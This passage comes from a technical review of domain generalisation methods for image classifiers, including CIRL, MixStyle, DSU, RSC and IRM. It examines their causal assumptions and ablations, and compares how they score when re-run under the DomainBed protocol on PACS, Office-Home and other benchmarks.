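Amplitude mixing alone gains 5.1 points, about four fifths of the full method's 6.4-point gain. The factorisation loss and the mask together gain 4.7 points without mixing. These gains must overlap, since they would otherwise add up to nearly 10 points. The loss and mask add only 1.3 points when mixing is already used, and mixing adds only 1.7 points to the loss and mask.

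FACT shows the same pattern. From the same baseline, mixing alone reached 83.44%, the consistency loss alone 82.71%, and both together 84.51%. Without mixing, the consistency loss compares two versions of an image that differ only in random cropping, flipping and colour changes. Any training that stops a network from depending on a few fragile features may therefore produce much of the gain, whether or not the method has a causal interpretation.

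Adding the factorisation loss and the mask to mixing raises average accuracy by 1.3 points. Most of that gain comes from sketches, where accuracy rises from 79.5% to 82.7%. Cartoons gain 1.9 points, and paintings and photographs hardly change. The mask accounts for 0.9 of the 1.3 points, but its effect without the factorisation loss is unknown because the table has no row for that combination.

Scores differ between the two papers by as much as these effects. CIRL's version with mixing alone scores 1.5 points higher than FACT's, possibly because CIRL's version also includes a term for stable features, or because the groups chose checkpoints differently. CIRL's baseline matches FACT's to the second decimal in all four domains, so Lv and colleagues presumably copied it. If so, some of the 5.1 points credited to mixing could come from other differences in the training code.

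### Whether amplitude is non-causal

CIRL treats a change of amplitude as an intervention on $U$. This is valid only if amplitude has no bearing on the label.

The Fourier paper tested the assumption by training networks without ImageNet weights on one PACS domain at a time, using original, phase-only or amplitude-only images. Phase-only training did better than training on the originals in 11 of 16 combinations of training and test domain. The gains were largest with sketches. A network trained on cartoons improved by 18.6 points on sketches but lost 11.5 points on photographs, and the paper suggests that recognising photographs may also require amplitude.

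They conclude that amplitude "hardly contains any meaningful semantics", because amplitude-only training lowered accuracy in nearly every case. But amplitude probably does carry some information about the label. Within a single domain, amplitude-only training lowered accuracy by 14 to 22 points. Random guessing among seven classes scores about 14%, so even a 22-point drop would reduce a network to chance only if it had started at about 36%.

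Results on Office-Home also cast doubt on the assumption that amplitude is irrelevant to the label. FACT's best score there was 66.56%, with weak mixing ($\eta=0.2$). At full strength ($\eta=1$) it scored 64.56%, slightly below ERM and 1.3 points below the same method with no mixing. Strong mixing should do less harm if the assumption were true, although the altered images may also look too unnatural to be useful for training. On PACS, however, full strength worked best.

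The later paper *Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption and uses a causal graph in which colour and texture influence the predicted class along with shape. Its examples are red and green apples, and wooden and fabric sofas. Its network has a separate input for colour, made by keeping the amplitude and replacing the phase, the opposite of CIRL's procedure.

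Tao and colleagues report 87.74% on PACS with ResNet-18, 91.06% with ResNet-50 and 67.79% on Office-Home, which is 0.7 to 1.4 points above CIRL's published scores. These results show that a network can use colour and texture without losing accuracy on new domains. They are not evidence that the method's causal graph is more accurate than CIRL's, because the method also uses 16 kinds of image transformation and learns how to weight them.

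Amplitude mixing also leaves many non-causal properties unchanged, because phase preserves the outlines of everything in the image, including the background. In a picture of a giraffe on grass, the colour and contrast may change, but the blades of grass stay in place. CIRL therefore has no direct way to remove the background cue in the paper's own example.

### Uncorrelated features and causal factors

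Taken literally, CIRL's model rules out the giraffe example, because grass cannot predict the giraffe if $S$ and $U$ are independent and only $S$ determines the label. The problem arises only when $S$ and $U$ are correlated in the training data, as they often are. Artificially altering $U$ can weaken this correlation, but only for the properties that the alteration changes.

The case for independent features is also weak. Lv and colleagues derive this requirement from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which changing the process behind one variable does not change the processes behind the others. The variables themselves can still be correlated. A long neck and a patched coat usually appear together because giraffes have both, yet both features help to identify a giraffe.

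CIRL's loss only removes correlation between features, so it would not guarantee independent features even if the causal factors were independent. For example, if one feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another is its square, their correlation is zero, although the first determines the second.

Independence would not be enough to identify the causal features either. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* notes that the same images, labels and domains can fit several candidates that are all independent of the non-causal features. It adds the condition that causal features stay the same when one object appears in different domains. CIRL's diagonal terms impose a similar condition, but only for changes in amplitude.

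Lv and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence about the features CIRL learns. Heat maps show CIRL responding to a giraffe's neck where the baseline responds to texture. Correlations between different features fall during training, but the loss directly rewards this. The classifier's weights are also spread more evenly over the features, with a standard deviation of 0.09 compared with 0.25 for ERM. This is consistent with the mask working as intended, but evenly used features need not be causal.

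Increasing the number of features from 128 to 2,048 changed accuracy on PACS by only 0.2 points. Lv and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, since they care about the total causal information. The result also makes it unlikely that each feature represents one particular causal factor, because the number of causal factors in an image should not depend on how many features the network has.

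No experiment in the paper tests whether CIRL recovers known causal factors. Such a test could use synthetic images with chosen shapes, colours and positions, and a label that depends only on shape, to check whether the features change with shape but not with colour or position. Accuracy on a held-out domain is a poor substitute because it can rise for other reasons.

Accuracy can also fail to rise when a causal method works as intended. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proposes a newer method that beat every baseline on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home with a frozen backbone. When the whole ResNet-18 was trained and photographs were held out for testing, the method scored 95.0%, about the same as ERM's 95.1%. CIRL also roughly matches ERM on photographs, where pretraining leaves little room for any method to improve.

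## What the four methods share and what they assume

CIRL's amplitude mixing, RSC's muting and the changes of channel statistics in MixStyle and DSU all follow one recipe: alter a training example, keep its label, and train the network to classify it anyway. Write $g$ for the part of the network before the alteration, $h$ for the part after it, and $T$ for the alteration, drawn at random from a distribution $q$. Training then solves

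$$\min_{g,h}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{T\sim q}\Big[\ell\big(h(T(g(x))),\,y\big)\Big].$$

In CIRL, $g$ does nothing, because CIRL alters the image itself. ERM is the case where $T$ does nothing.

| Method | What changes | Where | How strongly | Domain labels | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixStyle | channel means and standard deviations, towards another image's | after the first two or three stages | weight from Beta(0.1, 0.1), in half of the passes | optional | none |
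| DSU | channel means and standard deviations, by random noise | six places, from the first convolution to the last stage | Gaussian noise scaled to the batch's spread, each module active half the time | not used | none |
| RSC | features with the highest gradients, set to zero | last stage | a third of the positions or channels, in a third of the images | not used | none |
| CIRL | Fourier amplitudes, towards another image's | input image | weight uniform between 0 and a limit $\eta$ | not used | a masker and a second classifier, both dropped after training |

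The formula describes MixStyle and DSU completely. It describes RSC less well, because RSC's alteration depends on the classifier's current weights and the correct label, and is chosen to be damaging rather than typical. CIRL adds its factorisation loss and adversarial mask to the formula.

The formula doesn't force the network to ignore what $T$ changes. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the best possible classifier outputs the true frequency of each label among altered examples that look alike. The alteration makes colour a less reliable cue, but this classifier still uses it as long as an altered image's colours give some information about its label.

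### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) gives a causal account of why such training can help. In its model, a hidden common cause, such as the country a photograph comes from, influences both the domain $d$ and the label $y$. The domain determines some features of the image, $h_d$, such as the colours of the landscape, and the label determines others, $h_y$, such as the animal's shape. The image is $x=f(h_d,h_y)$. Switzerland has more cows than camels and more pasture than desert, so in photographs from several countries the landscape predicts the animal, although neither causes the other.

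An intervention would break this link. If someone moved cows and camels between pastures and deserts at random, the landscape would no longer predict the animal. This is seldom practical, but augmentation can take its place if

$$\mathrm{aug}\big(f(h_d,h_y)\big) = f\big(\mathrm{do}(h_d),\,h_y\big),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(h_d)$ means setting the domain's features to new values. In words, altering the finished picture must give the same result as altering the scene and then taking the picture. Ilse and colleagues call this intervention-augmentation equivariance. Shifting all the hues in a photograph satisfies it if colour depends only on the domain.

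Unlike CIRL's model, this one allows the two groups of features to be correlated, so it can represent the giraffes that always stand on grass. It also reverses CIRL's causal direction, so the label causes the shape.

Only CIRL produces an altered image that one can compare with a real scene. MixStyle and DSU produce altered features that may not correspond to any image, especially with DSU's independent noise. RSC is furthest from the model, because its mask can remove features belonging to $h_y$ as easily as those belonging to $h_d$.

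Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that users usually cannot check the condition. An augmentation may alter only some of the domain's features, or damage some of the label's features. They argue that such an augmentation can still help if it removes more misleading information than useful information.

They also propose a way to choose augmentations. For each candidate, they train a classifier to predict the domain from augmented images, then keep the candidate that makes this classifier least accurate. This test measures only how much domain information an augmentation destroys. Blanking out the whole image would score best, so someone still has to draw up a list of sensible candidates first. MixStyle and DSU might not score well, because the source domain remains identifiable from the channel statistics after either is applied.

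### When agreement between two views isolates content

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove a more precise result, for training without labels. Hidden variables of two kinds generate each image: content $c$, which the augmentation leaves alone, and style $s$, which it may change. The original is $x=f(c,s)$ and the augmented view is $\tilde x=f(c,\tilde s)$. Content may influence style, but not the reverse. An encoder $g$ maps each image to $n_c$ numbers between 0 and 1, where $n_c$ is the number of content variables, and training minimises

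$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H\big(g(x)\big).$$

The first term rewards agreement between the two views. The second is the entropy of the features, which is highest when they fill the available range evenly. Without the entropy term, an encoder could reach perfect agreement by giving every image the same features.

The theorem is that any encoder that minimises this objective satisfies $g(x)=k(c)$ for some invertible function $k$. Its features therefore contain all the information about content and none about style beyond what content implies. The proof first constructs an encoder that depends only on content and spreads its features evenly over the range, which achieves the lowest possible value of the objective. Every other minimiser must therefore also produce identical features across views and spread them evenly. If the features depended on style, some changes of style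 would make them differ between views. The even spread guarantees that no content is lost.

The result needs several conditions:

- The augmentation leaves content exactly as it was.
- The function $f$ is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, so two different sets of hidden variables never produce the same image.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and practically every combination of content and style has positive probability density.
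- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and can then take any value close to its original one.
- Data are unlimited, and training reaches the global minimum.

Content and style may be correlated, but the third condition rules out data in which some combinations of the two never occur, so the theorem would not apply if every giraffe stood on grass.

In simulations that met the conditions closely, the learned features predicted content almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 to 1.00. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on rendered images of seven kinds of object, using different augmentations, and tested how well a linear classifier could read the object's class from the features. It scored 0.42 with colour distortion alone, 0.14 with small crops alone, and a perfect 1.00 with both. Cropping alone left the background colour unchanged, and the network encoded that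 instead of the class. When they changed the hidden variables directly and rendered new images, the features always preserved the class.

An augmentation thus defines content as whatever it leaves unchanged, whether or not that is related to the label. In CIRL, this includes the outlines of the background.

The theorem does not cover any of the four methods as they stand. MixStyle, DSU and RSC have no agreement term and learn from labels instead. CIRL comes closest, because its factorisation loss has the same form as that of Barlow Twins, a method for learning without labels. Every encoder that minimises von Kügelgen and colleagues' objective also minimises the Barlow Twins loss, but the reverse may not hold, because low correlation is a weaker condition than high entropy.

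The theorem suggests a better reason for CIRL's independence requirement than the one Lv and colleagues give. In the theorem, the learned features are independent even when the true content variables are not, because features that fill the range evenly don't use capacity to repeat information. Independence then helps preserve information about content as a whole, without any single feature having to match a single cause.

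### A worked example with shape and style

Suppose there are two equally common classes and two cues, shape and style. Shape indicates the correct class 90% of the time in every domain, while style does so 95% of the time in the source domains. Within each class, the two cues' errors are independent.

The most accurate classifier for the source domains weights each cue by its log-odds, which are $\ln(90/10)=2.2$ for shape and $\ln(95/5)=2.9$ for style. Style has the larger weight, so this classifier always predicts the class that style indicates, even when shape indicates another. The table compares it with a classifier that uses only shape.

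| Target domain | Shape correct | Style correct | Accuracy when following style | Accuracy when ignoring style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| like the sources | 90% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| style uninformative | 90% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| style reversed | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| shape uninformative | 50% | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| shape reversed | 5% | 95% | 95% | 5% |

Ignoring style lowers accuracy by 5 points if nothing changes, and helps once style indicates the correct class less than 90% of the time. When the shift affects shape instead, the same training is very harmful. This could happen when the viewpoint changes, or in a task where colour identifies the class and outlines vary.

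Source data is not enough to decide which classifier to use. With training-domain validation, we would choose the classifier that relies on style, because it scores 95% on held-out source images and the other scores 90%. Holding out one source domain at a time would not help, because style is equally reliable in every source domain.

MixStyle can reverse this preference. One module gives about 20% of images an almost complete set of another image's statistics. If those statistics are the style, the partner's style matches the label only half the time, so during training style is correct in about $0.8\times95\%+0.2\times50\%=86\%$ of cases. Shape is correct in 90%, so the best classifier now follows shape. The two cues are equally reliable when 11% of images are swapped in this way. But if shape were correct only 80% of the time, style would still be more reliable at 86%, and a single module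 would leave every decision unchanged.

RSC behaves differently because it does not distinguish style from other features. Suppose each class has one feature that detects its shape and one that detects its style, with the log-odds above as weights. For a linear classifier the gradients equal the weights, so muting the one feature out of four with the largest gradient removes the correct class's style detector, and the network has to learn more from shape. If style is correct only 80% of the time in the sources, its weight is $\ln(80/20)=1.4$, below the 2.2 for shape. RSC then mutes shape and trains the network to rely more on style.

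When one weight overtakes the other, RSC starts muting the cue with the larger weight, which pushes the two weights towards each other. If they ended up equal, the classifier would have to guess whenever the cues disagreed, and it would be right 47.5% of the time in a target domain with style reversed. Relying on several cues protects against the worst errors, but it also reduces the benefit of a good cue. If style was the stronger cue in the sources, RSC would improve greatly on ERM's 5%, but if shape was stronger, ERM would follow shape and score 90%, and RSC would nearly halve that accuracy.

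A test on real images found no sign that RSC makes a network rely more on the object and less on the background. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, pasted objects onto different backgrounds and compared a network's predictions for the same object. Their index is 1 if the background makes no difference and falls towards 0 as the predictions diverge. It was 0.5428 for ERM, 0.5412 for RSC and 0.6619 for spectral decoupling, which penalises large class scores. The test used one dataset and one pretrained network, a vision transformer rather than a ResNet, so it doesn't rule out a benefit elsewhere.

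The example simplifies one aspect of benchmarks such as PACS, where style is a poor guide to the label because every class appears as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The main difficulty there is that an unfamiliar style changes the features the network uses to recognise shape. Altering the statistics in training can help with that too, by making those features work over a wider range of styles.

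### Invariant risk minimisation

All four methods fix in advance what should not matter. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to learn it from differences between the source domains. It therefore needs domain labels. Write $\Phi$ for the features, $\beta$ for the classifier on top of them, and $R^e(\Phi,\beta)$ for the average loss in source domain $e$. With $E$ source domains, IRM solves

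$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\; \frac1E\sum_{e} R^e(\Phi,\beta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta\in\arg\min_{\beta'} R^e(\Phi,\beta')\;\text{ for every } e.$$

IRM's constraint requires one classifier to be optimal in each source domain separately. Suppose style is correct 92% of the time in one source domain and 98% in another. The best weight on style is then 2.4 in the first and 3.9 in the second, so no single classifier that uses both cues is optimal in both domains. The best weight on shape alone is 2.2 in both domains. IRM would therefore discard style and keep shape, without needing labels that identify the two cues. If style were correct 95% of the time in both domains, however, the constraint would not exclude it.

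The constrained problem is hard to solve, so in practice IRM replaces the constraint with a penalty on the gradient, which is zero when $\beta$ is optimal:

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\; \frac1E\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi,\beta)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_\beta R^e(\Phi,\beta)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses when IRM recovers the right features. In its model, the label determines the average of some invariant features in the same way in every domain, and the average of $d_e$ environmental features in a way that differs between domains. If the image is a linear function of these features and the learner has unlimited data from each source domain, the best solution to IRM's problem uses only the invariant features if and only if the number of source domains, $E$, is greater than $d_e$.

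With too few source domains, IRM can accept a combination of environmental features as invariant when it is not. Suppose there are two source domains and two environmental features with equal variance. For one class, the features average 1 and 2 in the first domain, and 2 and 1 in the second; for the other class, the signs are reversed. IRM would reject each feature on its own because its relationship to the label differs between the domains. But for the first class, their sum averages 3 in both domains, and it predicts the label equally well in both. IRM therefore accepts the sum as invariant, and favours using it because it lowers the loss. In a new domain where the first class has averages of −1 and −2, the sum points to the wrong class. A third source domain with averages of 2 and 2 for that class would expose the problem, because the sum would average 4 there.

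Each test on PACS uses three source domains, which is enough for at most two environmental features under this theorem. The differences in colour, texture, background and line between domains presumably involve many more.

Adding source domains does not give the same protection when the image is a non-linear function of the features, as real images are. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that ignores the environmental features on nearly all the training data but uses them everywhere else. The exceptions in the training data are exponentially rare in $d_e$, so the classifier almost satisfies IRM's penalty. In a target domain far enough from the sources, it behaves like ERM on nearly every image, and its accuracy is close to zero if the relation between the environmental features and the label is reversed there. The proof does not show that training would find this classifier,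 but IRM's objective does not reliably exclude it.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, find that the penalised version of IRM can also miss natural invariances, even in very simple problems like those that motivated IRM, and can then do worse than ERM on new domains. These failures occur even with unlimited data, and random variation in a finite sample makes them worse. IRM also did no better than ERM in benchmark tests.

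Both approaches therefore need information that ordinary source data may not contain. IRM needs enough domains that differ in the right ways, and augmentation needs someone who knows which changes leave the label unchanged.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) defines a strict standard for any successful method, which is that its classifier must be the best possible in every domain that could occur. The paper assumes that the source domains together contain every value of the causal factors, so a target domain may have new styles or backgrounds but no new kinds of shape.

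They identify two necessary conditions. The classifier must be optimal in every source domain, and the features must keep all the information in the image about the causal factors. The features may also contain other information, but if causal information is missing, no classifier built on them can meet the standard.

A classifier that meets the first condition is *sure* to generalise if one of three further conditions also holds:

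- Its features depend only on the causal factors.
- The source domains contain every combination of causal and non-causal factors.
- It is also optimal on every possible alteration of the source data that preserves the causal information.

Three or four source domains are too few to confirm the sufficient conditions for generalisation. Vuong and colleagues argue that methods aimed at these conditions work as regularisers, narrowing the set of classifiers that fit the training data. This helps if it removes classifiers that generalise poorly, but fails if it also removes those that generalise well, which happens when a method breaks a necessary condition. They give the example of colour jitter, an augmentation that is harmless for many objects but changes the meaning of a traffic light.

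The best evidence for this argument comes from a version of IRM that also penalises the amount of information in the features. When the strength of that penalty was raised from 1 to 100, average accuracy on PACS fell from 88.1% to 75.8%. Accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%, while accuracy on photographs stayed near 97.5%. Discarding information thus hurt most where the target domain offered the fewest cues. The paper's own method, which tries to respect the necessary conditions, supports the argument less persuasively. Vuong and colleagues write that it beats all the baselines on every dataset, but in their results other methods score higher on VLCS and Office-Home.

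They did not test MixStyle, DSU, RSC or CIRL. Published results give little sign that these methods break the first condition on familiar data. Zhou and colleagues measured 99.56% accuracy for MixStyle and 99.50% for the baseline on held-out images from the PACS source domains, though scores this high leave little room for a difference. DSU also slightly improved accuracy on its source domains, and RSC did so on ImageNet.

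The methods differ more clearly on the second condition. MixStyle violates it when applied at the last stage, which explains why accuracy drops there, but in the early stages the network can still keep whatever is useful. DSU is less likely to violate the condition at any stage because its noise averages out over training.

CIRL carries a greater risk because its factorisation loss directly penalises features that respond to amplitude. A feature that distinguishes a red light from a green one would be penalised, however well it predicted the label. The adversarial mask has the opposite effect because it trains even the weakest features to carry information about the class. Which effect is stronger depends on how much amplitude matters in a given task.

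RSC is the hardest to classify. Its muting can remove causal features, so it is not an alteration that preserves them. But the removal is temporary, and the network may learn to encode the same information in several places as a result. Vuong and colleagues credit ensembles with a similar benefit, since separately trained networks tend to learn different predictive features and together keep more of them. This could explain how RSC helps, but nobody has measured whether its features contain more causal information.

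The first condition also does not hold in every case. In the shape-and-style example, the best classifier in the source domains relies on style, so it fails when the link between style and label reverses. No single classifier is best in every domain, so generalisation is impossible by Vuong and colleagues' standard. They exclude such cases by assuming that once the causal factors are known, the rest of the image adds no information about the label. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption when they prove that a classifier generalises if it is optimal on the source data, it depends only on causal factors, and the target contains no new causal factors. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not make this assumption. In their model, environmental features add information about the label in the source domains, so a robust classifier loses some source accuracy by ignoring them.

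## Re-running the methods under one protocol: DomainBed

The published gains of MixStyle, DSU, RSC and CIRL were measured with different training code, baselines and ways of choosing a model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to remove these differences by giving every algorithm the same data splits, backbone, augmentation and tuning budget.

### The protocol and its first result

For each algorithm and each held-out domain, DomainBed draws 20 random sets of hyperparameters, which include the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and any algorithm-specific settings. It trains one model per set on 80% of the source data and keeps the other 20% for model selection. It repeats this procedure twice more with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, and reports the mean of the three results. The standard error therefore includes variation from both the hyperparameter search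 and training.

The backbone is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, except on two datasets of handwritten digits. Every method trains with random crops, horizontal flips, colour jitter and a 10% chance of turning an image grey. Colour jitter and greying change an image's style, so ERM already gets a mild version of the style variation that MixStyle and DSU are meant to provide.

DomainBed's first release compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, which required training 45,900 networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report which model selection rule they used for each result: training-domain validation, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation or oracle selection. With training-domain validation, ERM scored 85.7% on PACS, 77.4% on VLCS and 67.5% on Office-Home. The best earlier results they found were 84.5%, 75.9% and 65.5%. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the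 three rules.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ERM did so well because of the larger backbone, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. They add that the result does not refute earlier work, since other methods might improve with the same techniques. DomainBed's nine algorithms included IRM but not MixStyle, DSU, RSC or CIRL.

### Scores on five datasets

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method of the same name that averages a network's weights over many training steps. The paper compared later DomainBed results, including those for RSC, with its own runs of ERM, MixStyle and SWAD. The table gives accuracy in per cent. CORAL, which came second to CIRL on mini-DomainNet, had the best average among the earlier methods.

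| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, DomainBed | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| RSC, DomainBed | 85.2 | 77.1 | 65.5 | 46.6 | 38.9 | 62.7 |
| IRM, DomainBed | 83.5 | 78.6 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 61.6 |
| CORAL, DomainBed | 86.2 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 47.7 | 41.5 | 64.5 |
| ERM, re-run | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
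| MixStyle, re-run | 85.2 | 77.9 | 60.4 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 60.3 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |

The re-run ERM is the fairer baseline for MixStyle and SWAD because Cha and colleagues changed DomainBed's protocol. They cut the search from about 4,142 training runs per algorithm to 396 and tripled the number of training steps on DomainNet. On average, MixStyle scores 3.9 points below the re-run baseline and SWAD scores 2.7 above it. RSC scores 0.6 points below DomainBed's own baseline, and IRM scores 1.7 below it.

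On PACS, the methods are close to ERM. RSC scores 0.3 points lower, well within its standard error of 0.9. MixStyle is 0.3 points below the DomainBed baseline but 1.0 above the re-run one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran both feature-statistics methods alongside ERM in *Cross Contrasting Feature Perturbation for Domain Generalization*. ERM scored 83.6%, DSU 84.1% and MixStyle 84.9%. MixStyle gained 2.9 points over ERM on sketches and 2.4 on paintings but lost 1.2 on photographs, which is a weaker version of its original pattern.

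ERM's average accuracy on PACS with ResNet-50 ranges from 83.1% to 85.7% across papers that use DomainBed's protocol or a reduced version of it. This 2.6-point difference is larger than the average gains of DSU and MixStyle on PACS in these runs, so using a baseline copied from another paper can make a small gain look like a loss.

VLCS hardly separates the methods. RSC and MixStyle score within 0.6 points of their baselines, and IRM scores 1.1 points above its own.

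On Office-Home, MixStyle scores 6.1 points below the DomainBed baseline and 7.2 below the re-run one. RSC loses 1.0 point and IRM loses 2.2, though IRM's standard error is also 2.2.

Differences on TerraIncognita are hard to interpret because ERM's standard error is 1.8 points. RSC and IRM score slightly above ERM, while MixStyle scores 3.8 points below its re-run baseline. *Cross-Domain Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports 41.5% for DSU and 46.1% for ERM. It takes the ERM score from earlier work, but the gap is more than twice the combined standard error of the two scores.

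Liu and colleagues also measured how far each method moves the features during training. DSU moved them about one and a half times as far on TerraIncognita as on PACS, while MixStyle moved them about equally far on both. DSU scales its noise to the variation within a batch. In camera-trap pictures, some of that variation presumably comes from the animals, or from lighting differences that have little to do with how an unfamiliar location will look. The measurement is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

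On DomainNet, MixStyle scores 34.0%, which is 6.9 points below the DomainBed ERM baseline and 10.0 below the re-run one. IRM is 7.0 points below the DomainBed baseline, and RSC is 2.0 below it. DSU comes closer to ERM, scoring 42.6% against ERM's 43.8% in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

None of these comparisons includes CIRL, so they neither support nor weaken its published gains.

### The larger backbone

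The MixStyle, DSU, RSC and CIRL papers all report their main PACS gains with a ResNet-18. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* runs the full DomainBed search with that smaller backbone, which helps separate the effect of the protocol from the effect of the network.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
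| ERM | 79.8 | 75.8 | 60.6 | 38.8 | 35.3 | 58.1 |
| MixStyle | 82.6 | 75.2 | 59.6 | 40.9 | 33.9 | 58.4 |
| RSC | 80.5 | 75.4 | 58.4 | 39.4 | 27.9 | 56.3 |
| IRM | 80.9 | 75.1 | 58.0 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 56.6 |

ERM scores 79.8% on PACS, within the 79.0% to 79.9% range of the baselines in the original papers. MixStyle gains 2.8 points over ERM, compared with 3.3 originally without domain labels, so most of its advantage on PACS remains under random search and selection on source data. With ResNet-50, the advantage shrinks to about one point because the larger network already handles much of the change in style. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' runs, ERM scored 78.7% on sketches with ResNet-50, compared with about 69% with ResNet-18 in the original experiments.

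RSC's gain on PACS falls from the published 5.2 points to 0.7 with the same backbone, so the larger network can't be the main cause here. Other groups who retrained RSC with its published settings still found gains of about 2 to 3 points. Those settings were chosen by comparing results on the PACS test domains, whereas DomainBed samples its own settings and chooses among them using source data. We would expect the further fall to 0.7 if RSC works best with settings that can't be identified from source data.

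With ResNet-50, RSC's published gain of 4.5 points on PACS became a loss of 0.3 in DomainBed. DomainBed's baseline scores 2.2 points higher than the RSC paper's, and RSC itself scores 2.6 points lower, so the stronger baseline explains a little under half of the change.

The comparison also casts doubt on MixStyle's very low scores with ResNet-50. Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raises ERM's score by at least 5 points on both Office-Home and DomainNet, but MixStyle gains only 0.8 on Office-Home and 0.1 on DomainNet.

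MixStyle's settings may explain part of its 7-point loss with ResNet-50. Cha and colleagues chose the settings specific to MixStyle on PACS alone. They used the version with domain labels and placed modules after the first three stages. Zhou and colleagues, who designed MixStyle, had placed them after only the first two stages on Office-Home, where domain labels also lowered accuracy. A ResNet-50 run with their Office-Home settings would show how much of the loss is due to this difference. Until then, the smaller ResNet-18 deficits of 1.0 point on Office-Home and 1.4 on DomainNet are a better guide to the method itself.

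Changing feature statistics does not always reduce accuracy on Office-Home with the larger backbone. Li, Zhang and colleagues' own method, CCFP, learns how far to shift each channel's mean and standard deviation, and trains two networks to agree on the original and altered features. It scored 86.6% on PACS and 68.9% on Office-Home, where ERM scored 66.5%. Requiring two networks to agree also raised DSU's accuracy on PACS from 84.1% to 85.5%, so part of CCFP's advantage probably comes from that requirement.

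### What oracle selection adds

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured how far oracle selection raises ERM's scores on the DomainBed datasets. Yu and colleagues also measured the effect of oracle selection, using DomainNet and NICO++, a dataset of 60 classes whose domains are settings such as grass, water and dim light. They divided DomainNet's six domains into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other, and did the same with NICO++.

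| Test | Selection on source data | Oracle selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7 | 87.1 | +1.4 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 77.8 | +0.4 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.1 | −0.4 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 | 52.7 | +5.5 |
| DomainNet, one domain held out | 41.2 | 41.6 | +0.4 |
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 39.94 | 40.76 | +0.82 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 41.64 | 41.71 | +0.07 |
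| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 74.28 | 75.54 | +1.26 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 76.71 | 77.20 | +0.49 |

The first five differences can be negative because DomainBed's oracle rule uses only the final checkpoint of each run and bases selection on a separate part of the target data. Yu and colleagues took the highest target accuracy among all hyperparameter settings, so their differences cannot be negative. They also found that the advantage shrinks when the same setting must be used for several target domains. With three targets, the four differences fell to 0.53, 0.04, 0.72 and 0.10 points.

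The original gains on PACS were 3.3 points for MixStyle, 5.1 for DSU, 5.2 for RSC and 6.4 for CIRL. An oracle advantage of 1.4 points would be between a fifth and two fifths of these gains, so hyperparameter selection can account for part of such a gain but not most of it. On DomainNet the effect is small even compared with the narrow leads reported there. TerraIncognita is the exception, because its oracle advantage of 5.5 points is larger than any method's gain over ERM in the five-dataset table.

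These measurements leave out choices that researchers make before any formal search, such as where to place a module or which variant to publish. For RSC, a series of these choices on the PACS test domains raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Selection inflates a new method's gain over the baseline only when the new method gets more of it. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave all nine algorithms oracle selection on PACS, ERM scored 87.1% and the best of the others scored 87.2%.

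### Methods with sensitive hyperparameters

Random search has a cost of its own. If a share $p$ of the search range gives good results, the chance that at least one of 20 draws falls within it is

$$1-(1-p)^{20}.$$

The chance that at least one of DomainBed's 20 random hyperparameter draws works well is 99% if a fifth of the search range works, but only 64% if a twentieth does. The working share can easily be that small for a method with several sensitive hyperparameters. Even then, a good draw helps only if it is selected by validation on source data.

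MMD, which makes feature distributions similar across domains, illustrates the danger. It scored 39.4% on DomainNet in the first DomainBed release but 23.4% in a later one, with a standard error of 9.5 points. Yu and colleagues found that MMD's training loss did not fall within the usual search range, so they lowered one setting's range tenfold. MMD then scored 39.3% in their runs, the same as ERM, though they started from different pretrained weights.

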